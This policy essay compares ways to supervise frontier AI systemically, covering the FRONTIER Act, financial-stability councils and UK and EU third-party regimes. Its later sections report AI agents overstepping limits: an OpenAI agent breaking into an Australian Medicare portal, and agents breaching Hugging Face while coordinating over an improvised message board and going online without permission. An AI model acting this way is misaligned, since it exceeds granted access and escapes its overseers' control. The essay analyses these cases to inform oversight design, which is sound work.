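The July FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose its licence if the models it has verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. The penalty gives an IVO good reason to be strict, although it would come too late for the worst failures.

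Whether to use private assessors remains in dispute. In a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), Trahan and Obernolte argued that private assessors would be "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Institute for Security and Technology replied, in effect, that a market of assessors does not exist yet and that a government team could be faster and more independent with only about five laboratories to test. The institute's argument seems stronger for so few companies, but it would weaken if dozens of developers crossed the threshold.

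### The case for a new agency

The best argument for an agency is that no sectoral regulator can make a developer repair a shared model for everyone who uses it. Officials had to stretch export law in June 2026, after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required the company to get export licences for the models, and describes this as the first direct use of export controls on a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Export law controls who can receive a product abroad, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for American hospitals.

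Sceptics can fairly reply that developers are already subject to the law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and people who suffer harm can sue. But trade enforcement and lawsuits usually come after the harm, and neither routinely involves testing a model before release. Congress could legally extend an existing agency's powers instead, though that agency would then need most of the new staff and rules that a dedicated agency would need.

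Supporters also argue that expertise is easier to build in one place. A single team could study all the frontier laboratories and recognise faults it had seen before, while a dozen sectoral regulators would compete for the same few specialists and each see only the problems in its own sector. But a systemic supervisor also needs to understand the sectors that use the models. AI specialists may find out why a model misread a date. They are less likely to know that the mistake will stop hospital deliveries or leave a payment system short of cash.

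A dedicated agency would also make it clearer who is responsible for a risk. When ten regulators share that responsibility, each can assume another is handling it, as happened with American International Group before 2008. A single agency would have to explain itself to Congress after a failure. But it could also become a single point of failure, especially if the law stops other regulators from acting in its place. Congress could get most of the benefit without that danger by making the agency responsible for developers while leaving other regulators free to protect their own sectors.

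### The case for existing regulators

Opponents of a dedicated agency point out that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that makes up one answer in a hundred may be acceptable for suggesting recipes but not for setting drug doses. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made this case at the 2023 Senate hearing where Altman also testified. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and said that existing regulators could already act in their own fields.

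The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 similarly asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2 made security reviews of advanced models voluntary (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)), and Mills reports that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

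In practice the administration has since moved somewhat from that position. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's "current approach", and the SI Force's deadline for hiring auditors is hardly voluntary in spirit. The White House still seems to prefer acting through its own officials to creating a regulator with fixed legal powers. Acting this way gives it flexibility, but companies can't be sure what the rules are, and a later president could drop them.

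The argument for regulating AI by its use holds for most everyday harms, and a new agency would be badly placed to judge a hiring tool or a scanner. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks outside computers does damage before any bank or hospital uses it. And when a shared model fails for all its users at once, telling each user to manage its own risk does not fix the model.

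One practical worry is that a dedicated agency would duplicate existing regulation. The EU bank that Reed and colleagues describe already faces several incompatible tests for one credit-scoring system, and another regulator could add one more. The 2026 bills would limit this problem by regulating developers and leaving users to their existing supervisors. The July FRONTIER Act would expressly preserve general laws and rules on how organisations use AI. However, a very large bank that retrained a powerful open model might fall under both regimes, because the bill counts the computing power used to retrain an existing model as well as the power used to build it.

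Obernolte and Trahan were more worried about duplication between states. Their July bill would have prevented states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. One cosponsor, Scott Peters, praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). By December this view had lost support, and none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

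Opponents of a new agency also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The danger is real when an agency deals with only about five firms, depends on them for information and hires from the same small group of experts. Large companies may welcome costly rules that keep smaller rivals out. Schiff, who wants strong regulation, warned that lawmakers should not let it "lock in monopolies".

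Companies have already tried to shape the law that would govern them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The episode suggests that companies would lobby a small new office hard, although lobbying is not the same as capture and companies have useful knowledge to offer.

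Leaving the job to existing regulators would also carry a risk of industry capture, since banks and drug companies lobby their regulators too. But a developer would need to influence more regulators, and few of them depend on AI companies for information about all their work. Congress could lower the risk in a new agency by giving it public funding and its own testing staff, and by limiting employees' moves to the industry after they leave. Those protections would help more than choosing between one regulator and several.

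### Britain's choice and its later changes

Britain tried the approach that Montgomery recommended. In March 2023 its Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that rejected a new AI regulator because it would add complexity and conflict with the work of existing ones. The government instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

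- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- ways to contest a decision and seek redress

The principles had no legal force at first. The government also planned a central team to watch for risks that crossed sectors, so even under this plan it accepted that separate regulators would miss some of them. The team could inform and coordinate the regulators but could not order them to act.

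In November 2023 the government set up a specialised body, the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced AI systems. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, had no power to regulate companies or stop a release. In February 2024 the government accepted that the most capable general-purpose systems were a challenge for rules based on how people use AI, and that the developers of these systems might eventually have to meet binding requirements.

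The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models but did not publish a bill in the following year. Britain thus left the uses of AI to existing regulators while building separate expertise on the models. The institute lacked the legal power that would make it a dedicated agency, so a developer could still release a model if it disagreed with the institute's findings.

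## Who could give a binding order when AI agents fail across several sectors?

In an invented case, a developer updates a widely used AI model, and the new version misreads suppliers' order confirmations. Purchasing and payment agents at 100 banks, 400 hospitals and 1,500 retailers treat their orders as failed, and each agent repeats its last order every ten minutes. If an order costs $5,000, each organisation wastes $30,000 an hour, and all 2,000 together waste $60 million an hour. Some hospitals receive several years' supply of surgical gloves while others cannot get any.

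Several parties would have to act to stop this and clean up afterwards:

- The developer has to withdraw the update and restore the earlier version.
- The cloud provider, which runs the model for many of these customers, has to stop serving the faulty version.
- The banks, hospitals and retailers have to suspend their agents' authority to spend, cancel the duplicate orders and recover the money.

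Some organizations would act without an order. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, hospitals and airlines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes without being told to by a regulator, but its customers spent days repairing their machines. A binding order matters more if the developer denies that its model is at fault, or if withdrawing an update would expose other customers to a security flaw it had fixed. Hospitals might also hesitate to switch off a purchasing agent, because they would have to find staff to order supplies by hand.

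### Whom each body could bind

A council like the FSOC could not order any of these parties to do anything, but its members include the federal bank regulators, who can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. If they made all 100 banks suspend their agents, they would prevent $3 million of the $60 million wasted each hour, or 5%.

The bank regulators could do more if banks also held back payments that looked like duplicates, because hospitals and retailers pay their suppliers through banks. That would protect the money, although suppliers would keep shipping goods until they noticed that nobody was paying. A regulator may not be able to compel banks to do this, since a bank normally has to carry out a payment its customer has authorised.

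A board like the ESRB could only recommend action, and the recipients would have to act or explain why they had not. National supervisors could then order the banks to suspend their agents. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer for refusing. But the ESRB can address recommendations to the Commission only about EU legislation, so it probably could not use one to press for an order against a particular developer.

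A committee like the FPC could direct the financial regulators to deal with the banks' agents, once Parliament had added AI agents to its list. It could do nothing about the agents used by the hospitals or the retailers, because those regulators do not supervise them.

The revised FRONTIER Act would let the US government block dangerous models, so an agency with those powers could act against the developer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes an emergency order in the July version, but it would probably not cover an accidental purchasing error. The government might have a better argument if the agents kept buying after hospital staff had told them to stop, because the July text (U.S. House of Representatives) counts a model "evading control" of a user as one route to catastrophic risk. The harm would still have to pass the bill's threshold for deaths,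 injuries or property damage.

| Body and its legal basis | Developer | Cloud provider | Banks | Hospitals and retailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council like the FSOC (Dodd-Frank Act) | No | No, though bank regulators can examine its services to banks | Only through the bank regulators | No |
| Board like the ESRB (Regulation 1092/2010) | No, though the Commission can under the AI Act | No, though EU financial authorities oversee some providers | Only through national supervisors, if they agree | No |
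| Committee like the FPC (Bank of England Act 1998) | No | No, though UK financial regulators can order designated providers to act | Through the regulators, once Parliament lists the measure | No |
| Agency under the FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Yes, if the danger meets the bill's definition | Only as a developer of its own frontier models | No | No |

Without a new law, US officials would have to rely on persuasion or on powers Congress granted for other purposes. The Trump administration has developed a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer that wanted the government's goodwill might withdraw an update if an official asked, but it could also refuse, and a court would have little to enforce.

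### Why a council inherits its members' gaps

The empty places in the first three rows of the table have a common cause. A council or a directing committee acts through its members or the regulators under it. If P₁ is the set of orders that the first regulator can lawfully give, P₂ the set for the second, and so on, then every order the council can bring about lies within the union of those sets:

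P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

If no regulator can order a developer to withdraw an update, the regulators cannot do so together, however well they cooperate. A power of direction would not fill this gap, because it only lets the committee make a regulator use its existing powers differently than it would have chosen. The *Bank of England Act 1998* makes this limit explicit by forbidding directions that require a regulator to do something "it has no power to do".

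A larger council could draw on the powers of more regulators. If the heads of health and consumer agencies joined the FSOC, for example, it could ask them to use whatever authority they have over hospitals and retailers. Many of those powers would still not apply to the case. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which do not include software that orders gloves.

The argument does not prove that a dedicated agency is necessary, because Congress could give the power over developers that the council lacks to an existing regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission. A council that included the commission would then have that power. But Congress would have to pass the law first, and a council that finds a gap can only ask Congress to fill it.

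The FSOC has already found such a gap among its own members. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank regulators examine the work that outside companies do for banks, which could arguably include running an AI model. The regulators of credit unions and of the government-sponsored mortgage companies have no equivalent authority. The council has recommended that Congress grant it, but Congress had not done so as of November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

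A regulator's authority can cover one service but not another that uses the same AI. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X. Reed and colleagues explain that it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users seeing such images on the platform, but could not investigate the creation of the images by the standalone version of Grok, the AI system that generated them. A council with Ofcom as a member would have had the same problem.

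### The FSOC's financial activities test

Designation looks like an exception to this argument, because it brings a company that the Federal Reserve did not supervise under its supervision. The FSOC can therefore enlarge one member's perimeter without going back to Congress. However, it can designate only a company that is "predominantly engaged in financial activities". Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a nonbank company meets this test if at least one of these is true, counting its subsidiaries:

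- Financial activities produce 85% or more of its annual gross revenue.
- Assets related to financial activities make up 85% or more of its total assets.

The Act's definition of financial activities comes from banking law and covers lending, insurance, investment and similar business, along with some processing of financial data.

Suppose an AI developer earns $50 billion a year, including $5 billion from banks. Even if all the bank revenue counted as financial, the share would be:

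$5 billion ÷ $50 billion = 10%

The developer would need $42.5 billion of financial revenue to pass the revenue test. It would also fall short on the asset test, since most of its assets would be computers, software and cash for building them. Big cloud providers, hospitals and ordinary retailers would fail too, because too little of their revenue and assets is financial. The council could study the developer closely but could not designate it.

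The test is sensible because without it, the Federal Reserve could end up supervising a carmaker that also offers loans. When the council designated GE Capital, it did not designate the industrial parent, General Electric. It could likewise designate an AI developer's large payments subsidiary, but that would not give the Federal Reserve control over the parent's model updates.

The council can also designate payment activities as systemically important, which lets regulators set stricter standards for the financial institutions that carry them out. This might help with the banks' payment agents, but the standards wouldn't apply to a hospital whose agent orders gloves, because a hospital is not a financial institution.

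### An agency that can stop the model but not its use

An AI agency would have the opposite problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the safety duties fall on frontier developers and the organisations that assess them. The agency could make the developer withdraw the faulty update, but it could not tell a hospital to cap its agent's spending, have a person approve large orders or keep a manual ordering system ready.

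Those measures could matter more than the withdrawal. If every organisation in the invented case had capped its agent's duplicate spending at $20,000 a day, the most they could have lost together is:

2,000 × $20,000 = $40 million a day

Without the cap, they lose more than that in the first hour. A cap also works against faults nobody has thought of, and it does not depend on the developer admitting a mistake.

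Suspending a model can also stop uses that work well. The same model that repeats orders may be drafting discharge letters in the next ward without any trouble. The hospital can switch off only the faulty agent, but the agency might have to stop both or neither. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer knows its model's limitations and known failures but not how customers will use it. Customers often don't know the limitations. An agency that deals only with developers wouldn't know how the model is used either.

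Often another company adapts the developer's model and sells it to the hospital as a finished purchasing agent. If the fault came from that company's work, the developer would have nothing to repair. The company probably would not count as a frontier developer, since it would have used far too little computing power, and it would not be a bank. In the United States, neither the FSOC's members nor the new agency would have clear authority to order a fix, although the Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue the company for unfair or deceptive conduct.

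The FRONTIER Act leaves the use of AI to existing supervisors. This works well for banks, whose regulators can examine almost anything that affects their safety, but less well for retailers, most of which have no supervisor for how they run purchasing.

### How financial regulators reach technology suppliers

Financial regulators have gained some reach over companies outside their remit through the services that banks buy. The mildest method relies on contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues expect AI providers to resist similar terms for agents, because a provider cannot easily promise how an unpredictable system will behave. If a supplier breaks its promise, the bank has to enforce the contract.

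Britain and the European Union have gone further and given financial authorities powers over the suppliers themselves.

#### The UK regime for critical third parties

The UK rules have been in force since January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), as amended in 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider how many financial firms use the supplier and how heavily essential activities depend on it.

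The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names four companies:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The Treasury designated Google, Microsoft and Amazon as providers of cloud and other technology services, although they also develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of critical third parties. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to join the list by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of this by early December.

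The Treasury can reasonably defend waiting, because if agents still have as limited a role as the FPC believes, the failure of one developer might not yet threaten the financial system. But no regulator can use these powers against a developer until the Treasury has designated that developer. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes three months for the supplier to respond, followed by up to three more for a final decision. If the Treasury waited for a serious failure, the designation would come too late to help with it.

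Once a supplier is on the list, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Financial Conduct Authority can order it to do, or stop doing, "anything specified in the direction", after consulting the other two. The regulator can set the method and the deadline, and make the order take effect immediately if it reasonably considers that necessary. The Financial Conduct Authority can therefore give Amazon's cloud business a more precise order than it can itself receive from the FPC.

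The Act also protects a supplier from damages claims when it follows an order meant to reduce a threat to financial stability. Without this protection, a cloud provider that switched off a model might worry about lawsuits from every customer whose work stopped.

Regulators have less power to punish disobedience than to give orders. The law on critical third parties does not let them fine a supplier. A regulator can publish a criticism, attach conditions to the supplier's services, or ban it from serving financial firms. But it can impose a ban or conditions only if doing so will not threaten financial stability, and the Treasury designated the supplier because losing its services could threaten that stability. A full ban is therefore hardest to use against the most important suppliers. A regulator could more easily forbid new contracts until the supplier complied.

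In the hypothetical case, if the banks used the model through Google's or Amazon's cloud, British regulators could order the cloud company to stop serving them the faulty version, but they could not order an undesignated developer to repair it. The order might not help the hospitals and retailers, because the government says oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial sector. If the order were limited to banks, 1,900 of the 2,000 organisations would still have the faulty model.

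The Act does at least let the regulators demand relevant information from other companies in a designated supplier's corporate group. That would seem to include Google DeepMind, which belongs to the same group as Google Cloud, but not an independent developer whose model Google Cloud hosts.

#### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU has designated more suppliers but has less power to order them to act. On November 18, 2025, its three financial authorities published a list of 19 critical technology providers. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with telecommunications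 companies, data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms. As in Britain, several providers belong to groups that build AI models, but the list includes no company whose main business is developing them.

An AI developer could qualify in future. The Act covers outside companies that supply software or data analytics to financial firms, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The authorities would consider how badly the developer's failure would damage financial services, how important its financial customers are, how much those customers' critical work depends on it and how easily they could replace it.

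The criteria leave room for judgment. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some unlisted companies could have met the criteria, and notes a global outage on the day the list was published. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a major outage that day and was not on the list.

The authorities can inspect a designated supplier and demand reports from it. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says joint teams from the EU and national authorities do this work. One of the three EU authorities leads oversight of each supplier and can recommend changes. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't, much as a national authority must answer the ESRB.

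A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, that is up to about $2.7 million a day. A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face this penalty, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts with it.

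In the case of the repeating orders, EU financial supervisors could therefore make banks stop using the model but could not make the developer restore the earlier version. The Commission could act against the developer under the AI Act if it considered the danger serious enough. Together, the EU's bodies could bind more of the parties than the American ones can today, but no single body could issue all the binding orders, and the financial rules would still not cover the hospitals and retailers.

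#### Suppliers based abroad

The British and European approach is harder to extend to the largest AI developers because most of them are American. Reed and colleagues warn that a supplier's home government may object to foreign regulation. British guidance proposes working with the supplier's own regulator, which is sensible for a foreign bank. But an American AI developer may have no such regulator, so Britain would have to deal directly with the company or with a US government that might side with the company.

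Both regimes also judge suppliers by their importance to finance, so neither could designate a developer whose model ran purchasing in most hospitals but in few banks. Health ministries could set up a similar regime for their own sector, but the same developer might then receive different orders from several regulators. A legislature could instead write one designation test for any essential service, but it would have to decide which body would apply it.

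## Which form acts fastest?

A supervisor with the right powers can still use them too late. It has to notice a problem, decide what to do and get others to carry out the decision, and a new body must first be set up. In the invented case of the repeating orders, each hour of delay at any of these stages costs $60 million.

### How long councils and committees take

The FSOC could not designate any company until it had written a rule on how to do so. It published the rule in April 2012, 21 months after the Dodd-Frank Act became law. The first two designations followed 15 months later, according to dates from the Congressional Research Service.

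The time the council spent on each company is harder to measure, because the council kept the early stages of its reviews confidential. American International Group learned in autumn 2012 that it had reached the final stage, and the council designated it about nine months later. Prudential waited about 11 months and MetLife 17. Much of this time went to safeguards for the companies, which could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. The council may waive the hearing in an emergency, but it did not do so for any of its four designations.

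Getting another regulator to act took longer still. The council published its draft recommendations on money market funds in November 2012. The SEC adopted its reforms in July 2014 and gave the funds until October 2016 to comply with the main ones.

The Bank of England's FPC has acted much faster at least once. On March 11, 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it cut the countercyclical capital buffer rate from 1% to 0%. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up during lending booms. Bennett and colleagues note that the cut took effect immediately. The FPC sets this rate itself, so it did not have to wait for a regulator to write a rule.

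The March 2020 cut was quick because the banks already held the capital. The FPC had announced the increases that brought the rate to 1% in June and November 2017, but the full rate applied only from November 2018 because banks normally get a year to prepare for an increase. The cut lifted a restriction, whereas a supervisor in an AI emergency would usually need to impose one, so the cut is a poor guide to how fast a similar committee could make firms suspend their agents.

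The pension fund reforms are a closer parallel because the FPC relied on others to carry them out. It closed two of its recommendations on the funds in June 2024, citing the progress British and foreign authorities had made over the previous 18 months.

| Action | Part of the response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC designates MetLife | Deciding, from the final-stage notice | 17 months |
| SEC adopts money market reforms after the FSOC's draft | Carrying out | 20 months |
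| FPC cuts the capital buffer | Carrying out | Immediate |
| Authorities strengthen pension funds after the FPC's recommendations | Carrying out | About 18 months |
| EU authorities build the cyber framework the ESRB recommended | Carrying out | Four and a half years, with no use in a real incident |

The time taken differed far more between the FPC's two cases than between the FPC's pension reforms and the FSOC's money market reforms. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but speed seems to depend less on the form of the body than on whether its decision requires someone else to build or change something.

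### How long a new agency takes to start

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Dodd-Frank Act created to protect customers of financial firms, is a useful precedent for a new agency. The Act became law on July 21, 2010, and the bureau opened exactly a year later. It had the advantages of secure funding and of staff and rules from existing agencies.

When the bureau opened, it could not use its new powers over payday lenders and other nonbanks because the Senate had not confirmed a director. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a disputed recess in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him only in July 2013. The bureau's main rule against unaffordable mortgages, which had helped cause the 2008 crisis, took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the Act.

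An AI agency in the Commerce Department could start faster because CAISI already tests models there. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety plans
- licensing and oversight of the private assessors, the IVOs
- criteria for deciding when a developer has changed a model or a safety plan enough to trigger new duties

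The assessors could not begin work on day 181. They would have to apply for licences, developers would have to hire them, and they would then need time to study the models. Until they had done so, the bill's 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent danger would have little effect.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could be available sooner than its rules. It would belong to an existing official, the Commerce Secretary, and nothing in the summary ties it to any of the three sets of rules. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost at once, and most of its other measures after 18 months. If either bill became law on March 1, 2027, the FRONTIER Act's rules would be due in late August 2027, while most of the SAFE AI Act would start in September 2028. Regulators can also miss deadlines, as they did with many in the Dodd-Frank Act.

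An existing body avoids the start-up delay if it already has the power it needs. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Within days, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on the risks of AI agents, though following it was voluntary.

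Adding a power to an existing body also takes time, though perhaps less than creating a new body. The FPC asked for the power to direct regulators on mortgages in October 2014, and its powers over loans to owner-occupiers came into force in April 2015. The Treasury can add to the FPC's powers by order, but Congress would have to pass a new law to add to the FSOC's.

### What studies of many countries found

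Individual cases cannot show whether a body's speed came from its form or its circumstances, so economists have also compared countries. *The Macroprudential Framework*, a 2013 International Monetary Fund working paper by Cheng Hoon Lim and colleagues, examined how institutional arrangements in about 40 countries related to the time authorities took to respond to growing financial risk. Countries where the central bank had an important role tended to use macroprudential tools sooner.

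The study has several weaknesses as evidence on which form acts fastest. Most of today's systemic committees were new or did not yet exist at the time, and the researchers had to judge when a risk had become large enough to start timing the response. A strong central bank role also doesn't correspond to any one of the three forms, since central bankers dominate both the ESRB, which can only recommend, and the FPC, which can give orders.

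In *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (2019), Rochelle Edge of the Federal Reserve and Nellie Liang, then at the Brookings Institution, examined 58 countries, most of which had set up a committee of several agencies. Only a small minority of these committees had binding tools or could require regulators to follow their recommendations or explain why not. Most could do little more than share information and coordinate.

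In later work, Edge and Liang found that countries whose committees had stronger powers and fewer member agencies were more likely to use the countercyclical capital buffer, and that their decisions responded more to credit growth. Use was even more likely where the committee or the finance ministry set the buffer itself. This seems at odds with the finding by Lim and colleagues that a strong central bank speeds up action. But Edge and Liang measured whether countries used the buffer, not how promptly they did so, and relatively few countries had raised theirs at the time.

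Neither result shows that changing a supervisor's form would change how quickly it acts. A government that takes financial risk seriously may both create a strong committee and use its tools readily, while another may set up a weak committee to look active. Edge and Liang suspect that some of the committees are symbolic.

Suppose 20 governments want to act on financial risk and 20 do not. Of the willing governments, 15 create a strong committee, while only five of the unwilling do. Suppose also that 80% of the willing and 20% of the unwilling use the buffer, whatever committee they have:

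Strong committees: (15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 65%

Weak committees: (5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 35%

The 30-point gap appears even though the committee's strength has no effect. Researchers can control for credit growth or national income, but political will is much harder to measure. Better evidence would come from countries that changed the form of their supervisor while little else changed. Such cases are rare because governments usually reform their supervisors after a crisis, when everyone is more willing to act.

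### Ninety-two days in Australia

An AI incident in Australia involved a kind of delay that the financial studies barely cover. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in parliament.

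| Date in 2026, Canberra time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity team saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
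| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among those who learned of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 24 and said it happened on July 18 (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The tabled documents and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) date it to June. Albanese may have had only the month wrong, because the early morning of June 19 in Canberra was still June 18 in California.

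Of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach, 83 (90%) passed before OpenAI told the government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of runs by its agents, and another 29 or more to report it. A faster council or committee in Canberra could not have shortened those 83 days, because it would not have known about the breach. Australia's own security agencies had missed it, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why.

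Legally requiring developers to search for such incidents and report them quickly would have done more. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such incidents. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control over a model to the Under Secretary. But its summary mentions no duty to tell the victim or a foreign government, so Australia might still have had to wait for the US government to inform it.

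The government was responsible for the remaining nine days of delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Australia already had a specialised AI Safety Institute, but it heard no sooner than the Prime Minister's office did. A single reporting address, staffed around the clock by people who know whom to call, could have saved most of that time under any of the three forms.

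Officials also could not tell from the email what had happened. ABC News reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the notice. The consequences were mild because the agent had reached no personal information and the government moved the data to more secure systems. With a more harmful agent, officials would have spent those twelve days unsure what they had to stop.

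People can also notice a danger in time and decide not to act. On June 27, before the Hugging Face breach in July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI did not notice the breach itself until well after others had contained it, people familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

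### Why powers used in advance may matter more

These delays seem to support Nagaraj and Lee's argument that no amount of monitoring can prevent certain irreversible harms. Nagaraj and Lee treat reversible harms separately because faster reaction helps with those.

For reversible harm, the time to detect a problem and react must be shorter than the time the problem takes to reach a dangerous level. Their formula for the average detection time is:

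detection time = Δ/2 + Δ × ln(1/α) ÷ I

Here Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and I is the amount of information each check gives about whether something is wrong. Suppose a supervisor checks every hour, sets α at 0.001 and gets information worth 2 from each check. It needs about four hours on average to detect the fault:

0.5 + (6.9 ÷ 2) ≈ 4 hours

If firms then need two hours to stop their agents, the repeating orders would cost about $360 million. Checking every ten minutes would cut detection to 40 minutes and the cost to about $160 million. Most of the remaining delay would be the two hours firms need to stop their agents, so the supervisor would gain more by making them practise doing so than by checking every minute. The FPC has done something similar for payments by setting how soon the financial system should be able to make them after a disruption.

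For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee assume that the harmful act arrives at random, at a rate Λ. The chance that it happens at least once within a period T is:

P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the rate, Λ, is 2% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The formula does not include the number of monitors or how fast they react, so improving either leaves the chance unchanged. Taking the dangerous action out of agents' reach lowers Λ, and halving Λ reduces the chance to 4.9%.

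Some existing safeguards prevent harmful actions in advance. Trading firms block oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because nobody can undo a completed trade. A company can remove an AI customer service agent's ability to make payments instead of monitoring each payment.

Firms acting alone would probably invest too little in prevention. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee show that when harm can spread, each firm invests less than would be best for the whole group, because part of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall grows with the damage a firm's failure can do elsewhere. This is the usual economic case for a regulator, and it favours a body that can impose precautions before anything goes wrong.

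#### What the argument assumes

The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the harmful act is instantaneous, so nobody can interrupt it. The second is that the rate at which it occurs depends only on which actions are available to the agent, so monitoring and intervention cannot change it. Nagaraj and Lee also hold the rate constant in the basic formula, but this matters less because they show that the conclusion still holds if the rate varies for reasons outside the supervisor's control.

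The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If monitoring cannot affect the rate of catastrophes, it follows almost immediately that it cannot affect their probability. The simulation does not test this assumption, because it generates catastrophes independently of the monitors. The proof is valid, but how many real harms it covers is an empirical question.

Neither OpenAI incident fits the assumption well. The Medicare agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data elsewhere. If someone had noticed that attempt and stopped the agent, it would not have reached the portal. The Hugging Face breach came after at least two warnings, weeks apart. In both cases monitoring could have lowered the chance of harm, even though nobody can undo an agent's reading of a file.

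Yet the same incidents weaken the case for monitoring. Monitoring could have worked in June, but the staff who received the alert let the test continue. Blocking the agents' internet access would not have depended on someone on call making the right decision. The practical version of the argument is more convincing than the theorem because people often fail to use the time that monitoring gives them.

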